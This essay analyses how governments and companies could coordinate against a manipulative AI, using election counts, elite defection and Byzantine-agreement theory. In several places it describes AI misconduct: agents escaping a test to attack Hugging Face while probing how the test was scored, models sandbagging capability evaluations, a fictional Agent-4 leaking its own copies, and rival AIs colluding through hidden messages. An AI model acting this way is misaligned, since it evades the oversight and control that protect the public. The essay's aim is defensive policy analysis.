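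Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 changed this, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then a UN agency had done the preparatory work, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. COVID-19 did far more immediate harm than the ozone hole, but people still dispute its origin. The pandemic agreement that followed took more than three years to negotiate and does not include the United States.

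We can't tell from a handful of famous cases which of these conditions was decisive. The Chernobyl conventions also required little of the countries that signed them, since reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than switching off a valuable reactor or AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

An attack in July 2026 offers a partial test. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. They seemed mainly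 to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

People therefore waited 41 days after the first disclosure for an independent account, whereas Chileans had an official figure the same night. OpenAI itself attributed the attack to its agents, so the attack's origin was not uncertain in the way COVID-19's is. But people could still disagree about what the attack meant, since worried readers could point to hundreds of agents cooperating against an outside company while calmer ones could blame a badly secured test.

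OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). By 11 September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach, according to Axios, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The next day Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

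Others saw less need for restraint. Axios reported that President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, and ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court could enforce it. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed break-ins by its own models, so these responses can't be attributed to the Hugging Face attack alone.

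Chile's 16 parties had only to agree on the word No. After the Hugging Face attack, people had no single question to answer. They could call for a pause, outside evaluators, new laws or nothing at all, and no shared rule set out which should follow. The clearest coordination came about two months after the first disclosure, when Altman promised to match Anthropic's public offer. One rival copying another's offer is closer to Grace's account of how groups start to act than to a fire alarm.

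### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

Groups could imitate an election more closely by deciding in advance what would make them act and what they would do. Companies or governments could set a capability threshold, a level of performance at which they promise to take a stated measure. For example, they might agree to suspend any system that could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. This answers much of Gwern's objection, because the parties would argue about how to interpret the event before it happened. They could also act before anyone was harmed.

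A threshold's weak point is measurement, because some AI systems have deliberately performed badly when they recognised a test of their abilities. In Little and colleagues' model, errors of this kind could stop a threshold from working. Over time, people may also become so dependent on a system that they no longer want to enforce the threshold they agreed to.

Pinochet's example gives some hope that strict rules could be adopted. In 1980 his regime accepted a vote that was eight years away, and in 1988 the junta still expected to win. Companies and governments might likewise accept a demanding threshold while it seemed distant, or while each expected a rival to reach it first. They would probably want to relax it later, so any agreement should make changing it slow and public.

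A review on a fixed date would be closer to the plebiscite itself, and nobody would have to wait for an accident. Permission to run the most capable systems could expire every six months, say, unless a majority of the participating governments voted to renew it. The default would matter because an adversary that rules by dividing its opponents benefits from deadlock. If permission lapsed automatically, deadlock would switch the system off, so a manipulative AI would have to win over a majority of governments to keep running.

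In *The Political Violence Cycle*, Harish and Little (2017) describe how elections increase violence around polling day, when it can influence who holds power, and reduce it at other times because parties prefer to wait. Fixed review dates would probably concentrate lobbying and manipulation in a similar way. They could also encourage governments to put off problems until the next review, which would be dangerous if an AI could become much more capable in six months.

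Under either arrangement, a government might still doubt that the others would keep their promises. A treaty can reduce this doubt by making the promises conditional. Many treaties take effect only after a stated number of countries have ratified them, so the first to join does not bind itself alone. In Weingast's game, A would no longer risk challenging the ruler without B. Ratifications would also be public, so each government could see how many others were willing to act, which it could not learn from an incident. A minimum number of countries would not be enough, though, if the AI could survive in one that stayed out, so the treaty could instead take effect once its members controlled a stated share of the world's AI computing power.

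An automatic trigger could be abused. If an incident obliged every member to shut down one company's systems, a competitor could stage one to gain an advantage, and so could a manipulative AI that wanted a rival system out of the way. Pinochet similarly planned to provoke violence and then claim emergency powers to deal with it. Members would want to establish what had happened before doing anything drastic, but that could take weeks, as the Hugging Face investigation did. They could therefore agree to respond to an incident with a short suspension first, and to decide on anything more permanent based on what the investigators found.

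## How could rivals agree on the facts without trusting each other?

For governments to base a lasting response to an AI incident on an investigator's findings, rivals have to believe those findings. Opposition parties face a similar problem on election night. The ruler's officials usually announce the result, but the opposition doesn't trust them, and the ruler's supporters won't trust the opposition's figures. Some oppositions have avoided this problem by producing a count that people can check without trusting whoever made it.

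A parallel vote tabulation is an independent count or estimate of an election result from polling-station records. Officials generally count the votes at each station in front of party witnesses, then add up the stations' results somewhere else, where witnesses may see very little. A ruler can change the national total at that second stage without the help of thousands of poll workers. But if witnesses keep copies of the station results, other people can add them up themselves.

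### How many polling stations are enough?

Observers can get a good estimate from a small share of the stations. Venezuela had 30,026 in its 2024 presidential election. Suppose observers choose 1,000 of them at random, and a candidate's share of the vote varies between stations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the stations are of equal size, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

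1.96 × (15/√1,000) × √(1 − 1,000/30,026) ≈ 0.9 points.

The last factor is a small correction for having covered 3% of the stations. The size of the country hardly affects the margin, which would still be about 0.9 points with 300,000 stations. A sample of 100 stations would give a margin of about 2.9 points, which is small enough to expose a large fraud.

The formula only accounts for random error in choosing the stations. Suppose soldiers keep observers out of a fifth of the chosen stations, and the opposition's share there is 20 points lower than elsewhere. The estimate of the opposition's share will then be 4 points too high, and a bigger sample won't correct the error.

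Figueiredo, Gomez Duarte and colleagues (2024), one of whom used a pseudonym because of the risk, designed a count of this kind for Venezuela in *Estimating Vote Counts with Limited Electoral Integrity*. They used four earlier elections to rank voting centres from most pro-opposition to most pro-government, then divided them into seven groups with similar numbers of voters. They took roughly every 20th station from the sorted list, 1,500 in all, so that the sample included every kind of area. If a station failed to report, they assumed on the night that its result would resemble those of other stations in its group, and they planned to make further adjustments afterwards.

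AltaVista, the civil-society project that ran the count, put the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, at 66.12% and President Nicolás Maduro at 31.39%. Each figure had a margin of error of about half a point. The margin is smaller than in the example because stations within a group tended to have similar results, which had the same effect as cutting the standard deviation from 15 points to about 8.

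AltaVista had verified results from only 997 sample centres, about two-thirds of the number planned. By a rough calculation, Maduro would have needed to lead by almost 70 points across the missing third to tie, but he led by only 0.3 points in the most pro-government of the seven groups.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's opposition tried to collect the tally sheet, the signed record of votes, from every voting machine in the country. Infighting and disorganisation had hampered earlier attempts, according to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*. This time the coalition trained 90,000 party representatives to obtain the copy the law allowed them. They scanned a code on each sheet with a purpose-built app, which gave the campaign the vote counts immediately. Volunteers then took the paper sheets to scanning sites by motorcycle, car, bicycle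 and boat.

Shortly after midnight the electoral council, which favoured the government, declared that Maduro had won with 51.2% to González's 44.2%. It published no results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack. The opposition put its tally sheets online, and they soon covered 24,532 of the 30,026 stations, or 81.7%. On these sheets González had 7,156,462 votes (67.1%) and Maduro 3,241,461 (30.4%), according to The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025).

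The sheets were not a random sample, and the missing ones could well have come from places where the government was strong. The Carter Center didn't need to estimate the missing results, because the council had given the parties a list of registered voters per station before the election. The missing stations had 3,576,544 registered voters, and González led by 3,915,001 votes on the sheets collected, so he would have won even if all of those voters had turned out for Maduro. The sheets covered 83% of registered voters. With the same turnout and voting pattern, this argument would have failed if they had covered less than about 82%.

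*Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the election-observation group MOE Colombia, reached the same conclusion with fewer sheets by using the council's own total of votes cast. González led by 3.5 million votes on the 21,952 sheets the group could process, and the council's total left fewer than 2.9 million other votes, too few to erase his lead.

### Could the opposition have forged them?

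The government claimed that the sheets were forgeries. When voting ends, poll workers and party witnesses sign on the machine's touchscreen, and the machine prints their signatures below the results. It also prints a QR code containing the same numbers, a digital signature and a hash. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Caracas Chronicles' *Falsifying Vote Tallies is Very Hard* explains that nobody could have made the machines print new sheets without a key split between the council and the parties.

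Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024) decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 tally sheets for the Associated Press article *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*. They got 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro, but said the agency could not independently verify that the sheets were authentic. Matching codes can't prove that they were, because a forger could print the codes too. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) describes a small sample in which every sheet had all the security features, although the panel did not review the vote totals. The Carter Center examined several of the original paper copies and found the same features.

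These studies all started from sheets that came from one side, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Evidence from other sources helps more. Cazadores de Fake News, a Venezuelan fact-checking group, examined 50 videos of people reading out results on election night. *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition*, in Caracas Chronicles, reports that 18 matched the published figures exactly. In 23 others nobody named the polling station, and most of the remaining differences looked like mistakes in reading or adding. People who were pleased with the result were presumably more likely to post a video, so the videos help check individual sheets but are weak evidence about the national vote.

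Even authentic sheets would be misleading if someone had rigged the machines. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, explains why this is unlikely. Each voter checks a paper receipt and drops it in a box. Poll workers are supposed to open about half the boxes, which they choose on the spot, and count the receipts by hand in front of witnesses. A journalist told Kronick that they probably open closer to 30%. Even at that rate, if someone had rigged ten machines, the chance of poll workers opening none of their boxes would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

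It matters who chooses which ballot boxes to count. In the 2004 referendum on whether to remove Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, the electoral council chose the 1% of boxes that poll workers would count. The sample turned out not to be random, and some doubts about the referendum result remain.

The strongest evidence is the government's failure to produce credible tally sheets with different numbers. Its own witnesses were entitled to copies of the same sheets, and anyone holding a conflicting one had every reason to produce it, but by late August 2024 Kronick knew of no credible rival sheet. CBS News' *Independent experts legitimize tally sheets proving Maduro lost presidential election* reports that Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, told diplomats that the ruling party had the same information. The council also cancelled three audits that could have supported its account.

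### Why did Maduro stay?

The count had several features a coalition could try to copy. It was on paper, which nobody could alter remotely. Tens of thousands of people handled the sheets, so the government could not stop the count by arresting a few organisers. Witnesses from both sides signed the same record, so neither could easily disown it later. The sheets were published, so strangers could repeat the addition and voters could look up the sheet from their own machine. The list of registered voters got less attention but was just as important. It capped the number of votes that could be missing, and the council had issued it before anyone knew whom it would help.

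This evidence was good enough for many outsiders, but it did not persuade everyone. The United States recognised González as the winner within days. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, which had better relations with Maduro, called on the council to publish its detailed data. But according to Garcia Cano and colleagues, the speaker of Russia's lower house said that Russian monitors had seen Maduro win legitimately.

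Maduro could stay in power even if the opposition proved he had lost. *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote* (Corrales and Kronick, 2025) explains that Chávez had installed the voting system while he was popular, to defend real victories against false accusations of fraud. Maduro kept it because it made his victories more convincing, and the army's loyalty would protect him if he lost. The UN Panel of Experts noted reports of over 20 deaths and more than 1,000 detentions by 2 August. González fled to Spain in September. Maduro stayed in office until American forces captured him in January 2026, and even then his vice-president took over instead of González.

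In Chile, the vote count gave the air force commander grounds to refuse Pinochet. Venezuela's opposition had better evidence, but no senior commander used it that way. Proof that an AI was manipulating people could similarly fail to stop it if everyone who could switch it off preferred to leave it running.

### What would people count?

Rivals would have to agree on what to count before anyone could run a parallel count of an AI's activities. There are at least four options.

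| What people would count | Who else could hold a record | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Victims and cloud providers | Nobody knows how many incidents there were in total |
| A model's behaviour | Outside evaluators | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Computing hardware | Chip makers, electricity suppliers | Owners may hide chips or misdescribe their use |
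| Compliance with an agreement | Inspectors from rival states | Inspectors may learn secrets, so states keep them out |

Computer chips are the closest equivalent to ballots, since they are physical objects and few factories can make the most advanced ones. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check compliance with rules on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a trace of the model they were training, and their owner would keep records of each training run. Inspectors could then compare the traces with the records.

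They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a company declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 1% of them for forbidden training, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the misused chips. But the check would miss any chips the company hadn't declared, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards, which would serve the same purpose as Venezuela's list of voters.

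*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. An adversary would have to defeat several of these at once, much as someone forging Venezuela's election results would have had to match the tally sheets, the receipts and people's videos. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested. Governments that signed a treaty today would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

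### Who checks now?

Independent checking has so far come mostly after incidents. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) says that OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on the same day, so readers could compare three accounts. Hugging Face, as the victim, had no reason to keep quiet and had been the first to disclose the attack.

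But the agents were OpenAI's, so investigators presumably depended on the company for much of the record of what the agents had written. If a company withheld some messages, an outsider might not notice. To help prevent this, companies could publish a hash of their logs every day. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but if anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the logs would no longer match it. This would not help if the company, or the AI itself, had falsified an entry before it reached the log.

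Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could watch the record being made, much as party witnesses do at a polling station. But Venezuela's witnesses were credible because rival parties had chosen them. An evaluator whom the company selects and can dismiss would be more like the 2004 sample. Competitors or foreign governments could nominate evaluators instead, but a company would worry about its trade secrets. Even a good evaluator would add little to public knowledge if the company could veto what they published.

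States have even less to go on. In September 2026 the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. A channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI's cyberattack for the other's, provided it trusts the other's explanation. The channel would provide a shared count only if the two also exchanged evidence that each could check, such as logs or access for inspectors. Without that, each would learn what the other wanted it to believe. The channel is still a reasonable place to start, because the two governments could use it to agree on what an incident report should contain before they need one.

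### How many liars can a group tolerate?

Rivals also have to agree on one version of events when some of them may be lying about what the others said. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out when this is possible, using the example of generals around a city who must reach a common decision by messenger even though some of them are traitors.

Suppose three governments, X, Y and Z, agree that Y will decide whether they all shut down their AI systems, but one of the three may be a liar. Y tells X to shut down, and Z then tells X that Y told Z to keep running. X cannot tell whether Y gave conflicting orders or Z is lying about its order, because X receives the same messages in both cases. X has to follow Y's order in case Y is honest. If Z is honest, it has to follow the order it received for the same reason. So if Y is the liar, X shuts down its systems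 while Z keeps running.

A larger group can outvote a liar. With unsigned messages, *n* parties can tolerate *f* liars only if *n* > 3*f*. Ten governments can tolerate three liars among them, but it would take thirteen to tolerate four.

Unforgeable signatures greatly relax this limit. X and Z could show each other Y's signed messages, see that they conflicted and respond as they had agreed in advance. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that honest parties can then agree despite any number of liars, as long as messages between them arrive and everyone can tell when one is missing. An AI that controlled the channel could break that condition by blocking messages, even if it couldn't forge any.

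If Y signed one false report and sent it to everybody, though, the honest governments would all agree on something false. They would still need evidence like Venezuela's paper receipts, which came from the voters and not from whoever announced the result.

The limit on liars also assumes that everyone knows who the parties are. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one participant can almost always pose as many. If one liar in a group of ten adds four fake members, five of the 14 members are now liars, which is too many when messages are unsigned. Signatures don't solve this, because each fake member can have its own valid signature.

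Treaties between governments are fairly safe from this attack because everyone knows which states exist. Public reporting of AI incidents is much more vulnerable, particularly if AI agents can create identities easily. Venezuela's parties avoided the problem with national identity cards and a fixed number of witnesses at each polling station. An incident register could give more weight to reports from hospitals, banks and other bodies that people can visit, though it might then miss harm that only individuals had noticed.

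### What if the counting tools run on AI?

An investigator with 70,000 messages to read would be tempted to have an AI read them. If ten governments all used the same model, a fault in it could make all ten report the same false conclusion. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's terms, all ten would be liars, even though none meant to lie. Using models from rival developers would help, but models trained on similar data may share faults. For simpler tasks, such as checking signatures and adding totals, governments can use ordinary software instead of AI, since it does these well and experts can inspect every line of it.

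For the rest, they could copy the hand count of paper receipts. The AI would first have to label every message as harmful or harmless and publish a hash of its answers. People would then draw a random sample, by a method as simple as pulling numbers from a hat, and read those messages themselves. If the AI had wrongly labelled 700 of the 70,000 messages as harmless, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the readers would still have to recognise it as harmful.

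If the AI had hidden only seven messages, the chance would fall to about 3%, yet those seven could show who had planned an attack. Elections don't have this weakness because seven votes rarely matter in a national total. To find something so rare, an investigator would do better to start from the victim's own records, unless the AI had been able to alter those too.

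## Who could defect from a manipulative AI's side?

Maduro could ignore the tally sheets because the people able to remove him kept obeying him. Every autocrat needs officials to announce false results, police to hold back crowds, and clerks to collect taxes and pay salaries. An opposition with evidence and many supporters may achieve little until some of these people stop cooperating. Elite defection means that insiders, officials or security forces withdraw their support from the ruler. An AI's supporters might include copies of itself and other AI systems as well as people, and each group may have different reasons to stay or leave.

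### How joint protest makes an army uncertain

Magaloni describes the link between protest and defection as a game with a ruling party, A, and two opposition parties, B and C. After the vote, A decides whether to commit fraud. B sees what A did and either accepts the result or protests, and then C makes the same choice. An opposition party that accepts fraud may get seats in parliament or jobs in the government, but its more radical voters leave it for the party that protests. If only one party protests, the army stays loyal and the fraud succeeds. If both do, the crowds may be too large for soldiers to suppress, or soldiers may refuse to, and nobody knows in advance whom the army will back or whether it will take power itself.

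Each opposition party is therefore comparing a safe reward with a gamble. It will join a protest against fraud if

E[W] > U + S − L.

Here *E[W]* is what the party expects from an open conflict, *U* is what a clean election would have given it, *S* is the change in its seats and other spoils caused by the fraud, and *L* is the future support it loses by staying silent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that silence is worth 2 to each opposition party, a successful revolt is worth 10, and a failed one is worth -5. Each party will protest if it thinks the army is more than 47% likely to abandon the ruler. Suppose the ruler gets 10 if he survives a conflict, -5 if he falls in one, and 0 if he leaves peacefully. He will risk a conflict if he thinks the army is less than 67% likely to abandon him.

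| Chance that the army abandons the ruler | Opposition's response to fraud | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 47% | Silence, in return for a reward | Steals the election |
| 47% to 67% | Joint protest | Steals it and gambles on the army |
| Above 67% | Joint protest | Accepts defeat |

Magaloni gives a real case for each row. In Mexico in 1988, the conservative PAN denounced the ruling party's fraud against a left-wing candidate but soon backed away from protesting. The PAN had gained a valuable block of seats, and according to the president's memoirs, troops were waiting in the basements of buildings in central Mexico City. In Georgia in 2003, President Eduard Shevardnadze declared a state of emergency and began to mobilise troops, but the armed forces refused to support him and he resigned. Kenya's ruling party, which had rigged elections in the 1990s, gave up power peacefully in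 2002 because it expected a united opposition to revolt if it did not.

Some of the ruling party's voters can defect as well. In the game, moderate supporters join the protest if the party commits fraud, while core supporters stay whatever it does.

The game's main weakness is that the army isn't a player. Magaloni acknowledges that she takes its behaviour as given, so the game shows why everyone's plans depend on the soldiers but not how the soldiers decide.

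### Insiders and protesters watch each other

Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, give the insiders choices of their own. Their model has a large group of opponents, who each rebel or stay at home, and a large group of insiders, who each support the regime or desert it. The regime survives if

w + λE > R,

where *R* is the share of opponents who rebel and *E* is the share of insiders who stay. *λ* measures how much the insiders matter compared with the opponents, and *w* is the strength the regime has without them, for example from a healthy economy.

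Insiders want to end up on the winning side. They stay if they think the regime is likely enough to survive, and they will accept worse odds if it pays them more. Opponents rebel if they think the regime is likely enough to fall, and they need better odds when punishments are harsher. Nobody can see what the others are doing, so they have to guess from public news and their own impressions.

Suppose *w* is 0.1, *λ* is 0.5 and 40% of opponents rebel. The regime then survives only if more than 60% of insiders stay. Insiders have good reason to stay if they expect nearly all their colleagues to stay, and good reason to leave if they expect half to leave. In the second case the regime falls, even though its economy and its opponents are the same.

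When a regime threatens its opponents, it also reassures its insiders, who then expect a smaller crowd. Paying insiders likewise discourages opponents. Tyson and Smith show that a regime does better to rely on payment when insiders matter a lot and on repression when they matter little. If an AI followed the same logic, its human helpers could expect good treatment only while it depended on them.

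Public information affects both groups equally in this model, even if insiders know much more. A ruler can't keep his officials loyal just by assuring them in private that all is well, because they also care what less informed people will do. An independent report on an AI could therefore influence employees who already knew everything in it, since they would now expect others to act.

### Why didn't the security forces save Milošević?

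In Serbia, Slobodan Milošević lost the election of 24 September 2000 to Vojislav Koštunica, the opposition's joint candidate, and refused to accept the result. Strikes and road blockades followed. Miners at Kolubara stopped supplying coal, which threatened to leave the country without electricity within days, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Trapped inside the military the day Milosevic fell* (2013). On 5 October crowds took over the parliament and state television, and Milošević lost power.

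Some of his police had stopped cooperating before that day. The Los Angeles Times (2000) cited a Serbian newspaper's report that special police had handed in their equipment and left because they no longer wanted to be accomplices. Belgrade's special units had refused for days to wear combat fatigues for crowd control. On 29 September the authorities reportedly fired several police officials, including the commander of the Special Anti-Terrorist Squad.

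*Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic, 2006) describes how opposition organisers planned to attach heavier consequences to repression and make the security forces less willing to use violence. Velimir Ilić, the mayor of Čačak, who led a convoy to Belgrade on 5 October, had been lobbying sympathetic people in the army and police. In a speech published as the Wilson Center's *The October 5th Mass March on Belgrade*, he recalled that two colonels on the staff of the army's commander, General Nebojša Pavković, came along in civilian clothes. Milošević asked the army to intervene, claiming that protesters had killed dozens of police officers. The colonels told Pavković that nobody had died, and Pavković refused.

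Ilić had reason to make his own role sound important, and he complained that other people were inventing theirs. But the United States Institute of Peace also reports that key police and army units refused orders to fire and disappeared into the crowds. It says Ilić led about 1,000 armed, disaffected members of the police and military, so fear of a battle may have influenced those units as much as conscience did. The army's restraint wasn't certain beforehand. *Vojska Jugoslavije u događajima 5. oktobra 2000* (Dimitrijević, 2021) examines the army's preparations for a possible intervention before it accepted the new president.

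The Special Operations Unit, an armed branch of state security, stayed out because its leader, Milorad Ulemek, had made a deal with the opposition, according to Detektor's *Mutiny in Serbia* (2021). The unit kept its links to organised crime, and in November 2001 it mutinied against the government it had helped bring to power and won concessions.

A founder of Otpor, the student-led protest movement, was a conscript in Montenegro that day. He recounts in Waging Nonviolence that his fellow soldiers asked him whether they should join the protest, perhaps with their weapons, and that he told them to wait. The opposition wanted the army neither to crush nor to join the protests. An officer confiscated the soldiers' radio, saying he didn't want them to hear misinformation. The next morning another officer shook the conscript's hand and congratulated him on winning.

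A ruler who orders an attack needs people to carry it out, and Milošević fell partly because soldiers did nothing. An AI that was already running might not need anyone to act, so the operators of its data centre would have to switch it off rather than just stop working. Coal miners could still harm it by striking, as the Kolubara miners harmed Milošević.

### What did Hungary's insiders contribute?

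Péter Magyar had been a Fidesz official before he took over Tisza, a dormant party, in 2024. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) explains that earlier challengers had come from the left, whereas Magyar competed for the same patriotic voters as Fidesz. He argued that Fidesz had betrayed its own programme, so conservative voters could oppose Orbán without giving up their politics.

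Other insiders spoke out in the last weeks of the campaign. Bence Szabó, a former police captain, gave a 90-minute interview to the investigative news site Direkt36. He described how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles inside Tisza, and how it had used a police unit that fights child pornography to investigate two of the party's IT specialists on spurious grounds. Two days later, one of the specialists told an interviewer how he had misled his interrogators. Szilveszter Pálinkás, an army captain who had trained with Orbán's son Gáspár, then told the press about a planned military operation in Chad. He said Gáspár had called a 50% casualty rate acceptable.

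It is hard to tell how much these interviews affected the election that Tisza won in April 2026. Polls had already shown its support rising for months. Ésik credits high turnout for the win and notes that Fidesz got only somewhat fewer votes than in 2022. Many people in rural areas had hidden their opinions but gained courage from seeing Tisza signs in the windows of ordinary homes. Szabó and Pálinkás probably did more to confirm what such people suspected than to win over Fidesz loyalists.

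Serbia's police could refuse to use force, while Szabó, in Hungary, could explain a secret operation that outsiders couldn't see. If an AI were working in secret, testimony like Szabó's might have to come before any refusals, because nobody would refuse to help with a plan they didn't know existed.

### Which people might leave an AI?

A manipulative AI might get help from those who benefit from it, such as the company that sells it, officials who rely on its advice and governments that use it in their armies. By Tyson and Smith's reasoning, they would defect if they expected the AI to lose, or if they no longer benefited enough from staying. A coalition could encourage them to defect by promising immunity to managers who come forward early, or by letting a company keep the rest of its business if it shuts the system down.

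Insiders would need to believe such promises. Ilić said that a senior officer in an elite police unit who had helped greatly on 5 October later lost his rank and ended up guarding locomotives at a railway station. Anyone who expected that treatment would have had less reason to help.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set mostly in 2027, illustrates how hard it could be to win over governments. A misaligned American system called Agent-4 leaks copies of itself after the United States and China shut it down, then invites other governments to run it. The United States threatens them with sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let its inspectors into their large data centres. The closest US allies accept, but more than a dozen countries refuse because they would still depend on the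 United States. To attract such governments, a coalition would have to offer something that did not leave them dependent on a rival.

Money would matter less to people who saw the AI as a friend or as the best hope for their cause. The most devoted would resemble Magaloni's core supporters, and a forecast of the AI's defeat would not change their minds. Others might be like her moderates, who leave when their own side breaks a rule they care about. Proof that the AI had lied to its users might persuade them to leave, especially if it came from another user. A warning from a group they disliked probably would not, just as Hungary's conservatives did not follow the left.

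Some people might also have helped unknowingly, such as engineers who installed software without realising what the AI meant to do with it. They would need a witness like Szabó. In the AI Futures scenario, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which Agent-4's developers set out their evidence that it is misaligned. Under public pressure, the company locks the shared memory that copies of the system could use to communicate.

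### Did AI company staff defect in July 2026?

In July 2026 staff at AI companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They are among the people a misaligned AI would most need, but they were objecting to a race between companies, so the letter is not an early defection from an AI's side. Someone can object to the race and still trust the system they are building, and none of the signatories had to choose between an AI's wishes and a human's.

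Signing was also a much smaller step than what Kolubara's miners did. The miners cut off something the regime needed, but an employee can sign a letter and go back to work. The signatories may not have been defying their employers either, since Amodei himself called for pacing the frontier two months later.

The letter could still be useful as a public signal. Employees who thought they were alone in worrying can see their colleagues' names, much as Hungarians saw signs in their neighbours' windows. They would then have a better idea of who might join them if they ever had to refuse an instruction. But employees' influence could be temporary. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, companies could replace their human researchers, perhaps leaving only senior leaders with access to the most powerful systems.

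### What if machines replace the people who might refuse?

Forethought warns that AI systems loyal only to a dictator could replace his soldiers and officials. If they did, he would also no longer be constrained by people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders, which *AI-Enabled Coups* describes as a crucial check on power throughout history. Strikes might not hurt him either. He would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

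The same reasoning applies if a misaligned AI, rather than a human leader, controls the machines. In Tyson and Smith's formula, automation lowers *λ* and raises *w*. With *λ* at zero and *w* at 0.5, the regime survives a rebellion by 40% of its opponents even if every insider deserts. In Magaloni's game, the chance that the army switches sides would fall towards zero, so two united opposition parties would no longer have a reason to protest.

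A reasonable reply is that an AI would still need people to make its chips, supply its electricity and give it legal standing until machines or new laws did these things. The AI Futures scenario includes several such limits. Agent-4 at first treats escaping on its own as a last resort, since it would have little computing power and no strong allies. Governments become its main targets because they have most of what it lacks. Even three superhuman AIs working together estimate that they will need nearly a year to make enough of a new kind of chip.

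Some of these forms of dependence would be more useful to a coalition than others. Existing chips would keep working for years if the factories stopped, so chip makers could limit an AI's growth but not quickly disable it. Cutting the electricity would stop a data centre once its backup supply ran out, though copies of the AI elsewhere would keep running. Bankers and company directors could stop an AI from making payments or signing contracts, but it might need only a few willing people to replace them. The best people to win over would therefore be those whose work the AI needed immediately and could not easily get from anyone else.

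The reply also weakens as automation spreads. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot currently costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Even before robots could do every job, an AI could automate the ones whose holders seemed most likely to refuse. Its dependence on people might then disappear first where it was most useful to the AI's opponents.

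Forethought suggests training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's system obeyed an illegal order, another's might not, and the ruler would again have to worry about divisions in his forces. Having several suppliers could also help against a misaligned AI, provided their systems did not share a fault. A company that used one compromised model to build the next could unknowingly pass the fault on.

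### Could an AI's copies turn against it?

Copies of the AI would probably be the hardest supporters to win over. Members of Serbia's security forces had different commanders, interests and consciences, so the opposition could approach them in different ways, but copies of a single model might all have the same goal. If that goal concerned the outside world, a copy could sacrifice itself for the rest without losing anything it cared about. Copies would have more reason to oppose one another if each valued its own survival, or if separate training or instructions had given them different goals.

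About 500 of OpenAI's agents did not join the Hugging Face attack. This shows that similar systems in the same test can behave differently, but it isn't evidence that those agents refused, since some may have been doing something else.

People could also try to separate the copies. In the AI Futures scenario, American officials isolate copies of Agent-4 from the rest before asking them to evaluate a rival system. Isolation would stop the copies from sharing plans or new information, but they might still coordinate without communicating. Unlike the groups in Weingast's game, a copy could often predict what another copy would do by considering what it would do in the same position. Giving copies different information or erasing their memories between tasks would make these predictions less reliable.

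### Would rival AIs help humans or each other?

A different AI system seems a more promising defector. If two AIs have goals that conflict with ours, their goals probably conflict with each other too. Humans might then reward one for exposing the other.

Some writers on AI safety expect the two AIs to unite against us instead. Advanced AIs could exchange many offers in the time people take to make one, and might hide the negotiations in ordinary messages. If they could examine each other's code, they would have better grounds to trust each other than to trust us. They might build a joint successor to pursue a mixture of their goals. We could offer one AI a small reward for informing on the other, but the other could outbid us with a share of everything the two would take from us.

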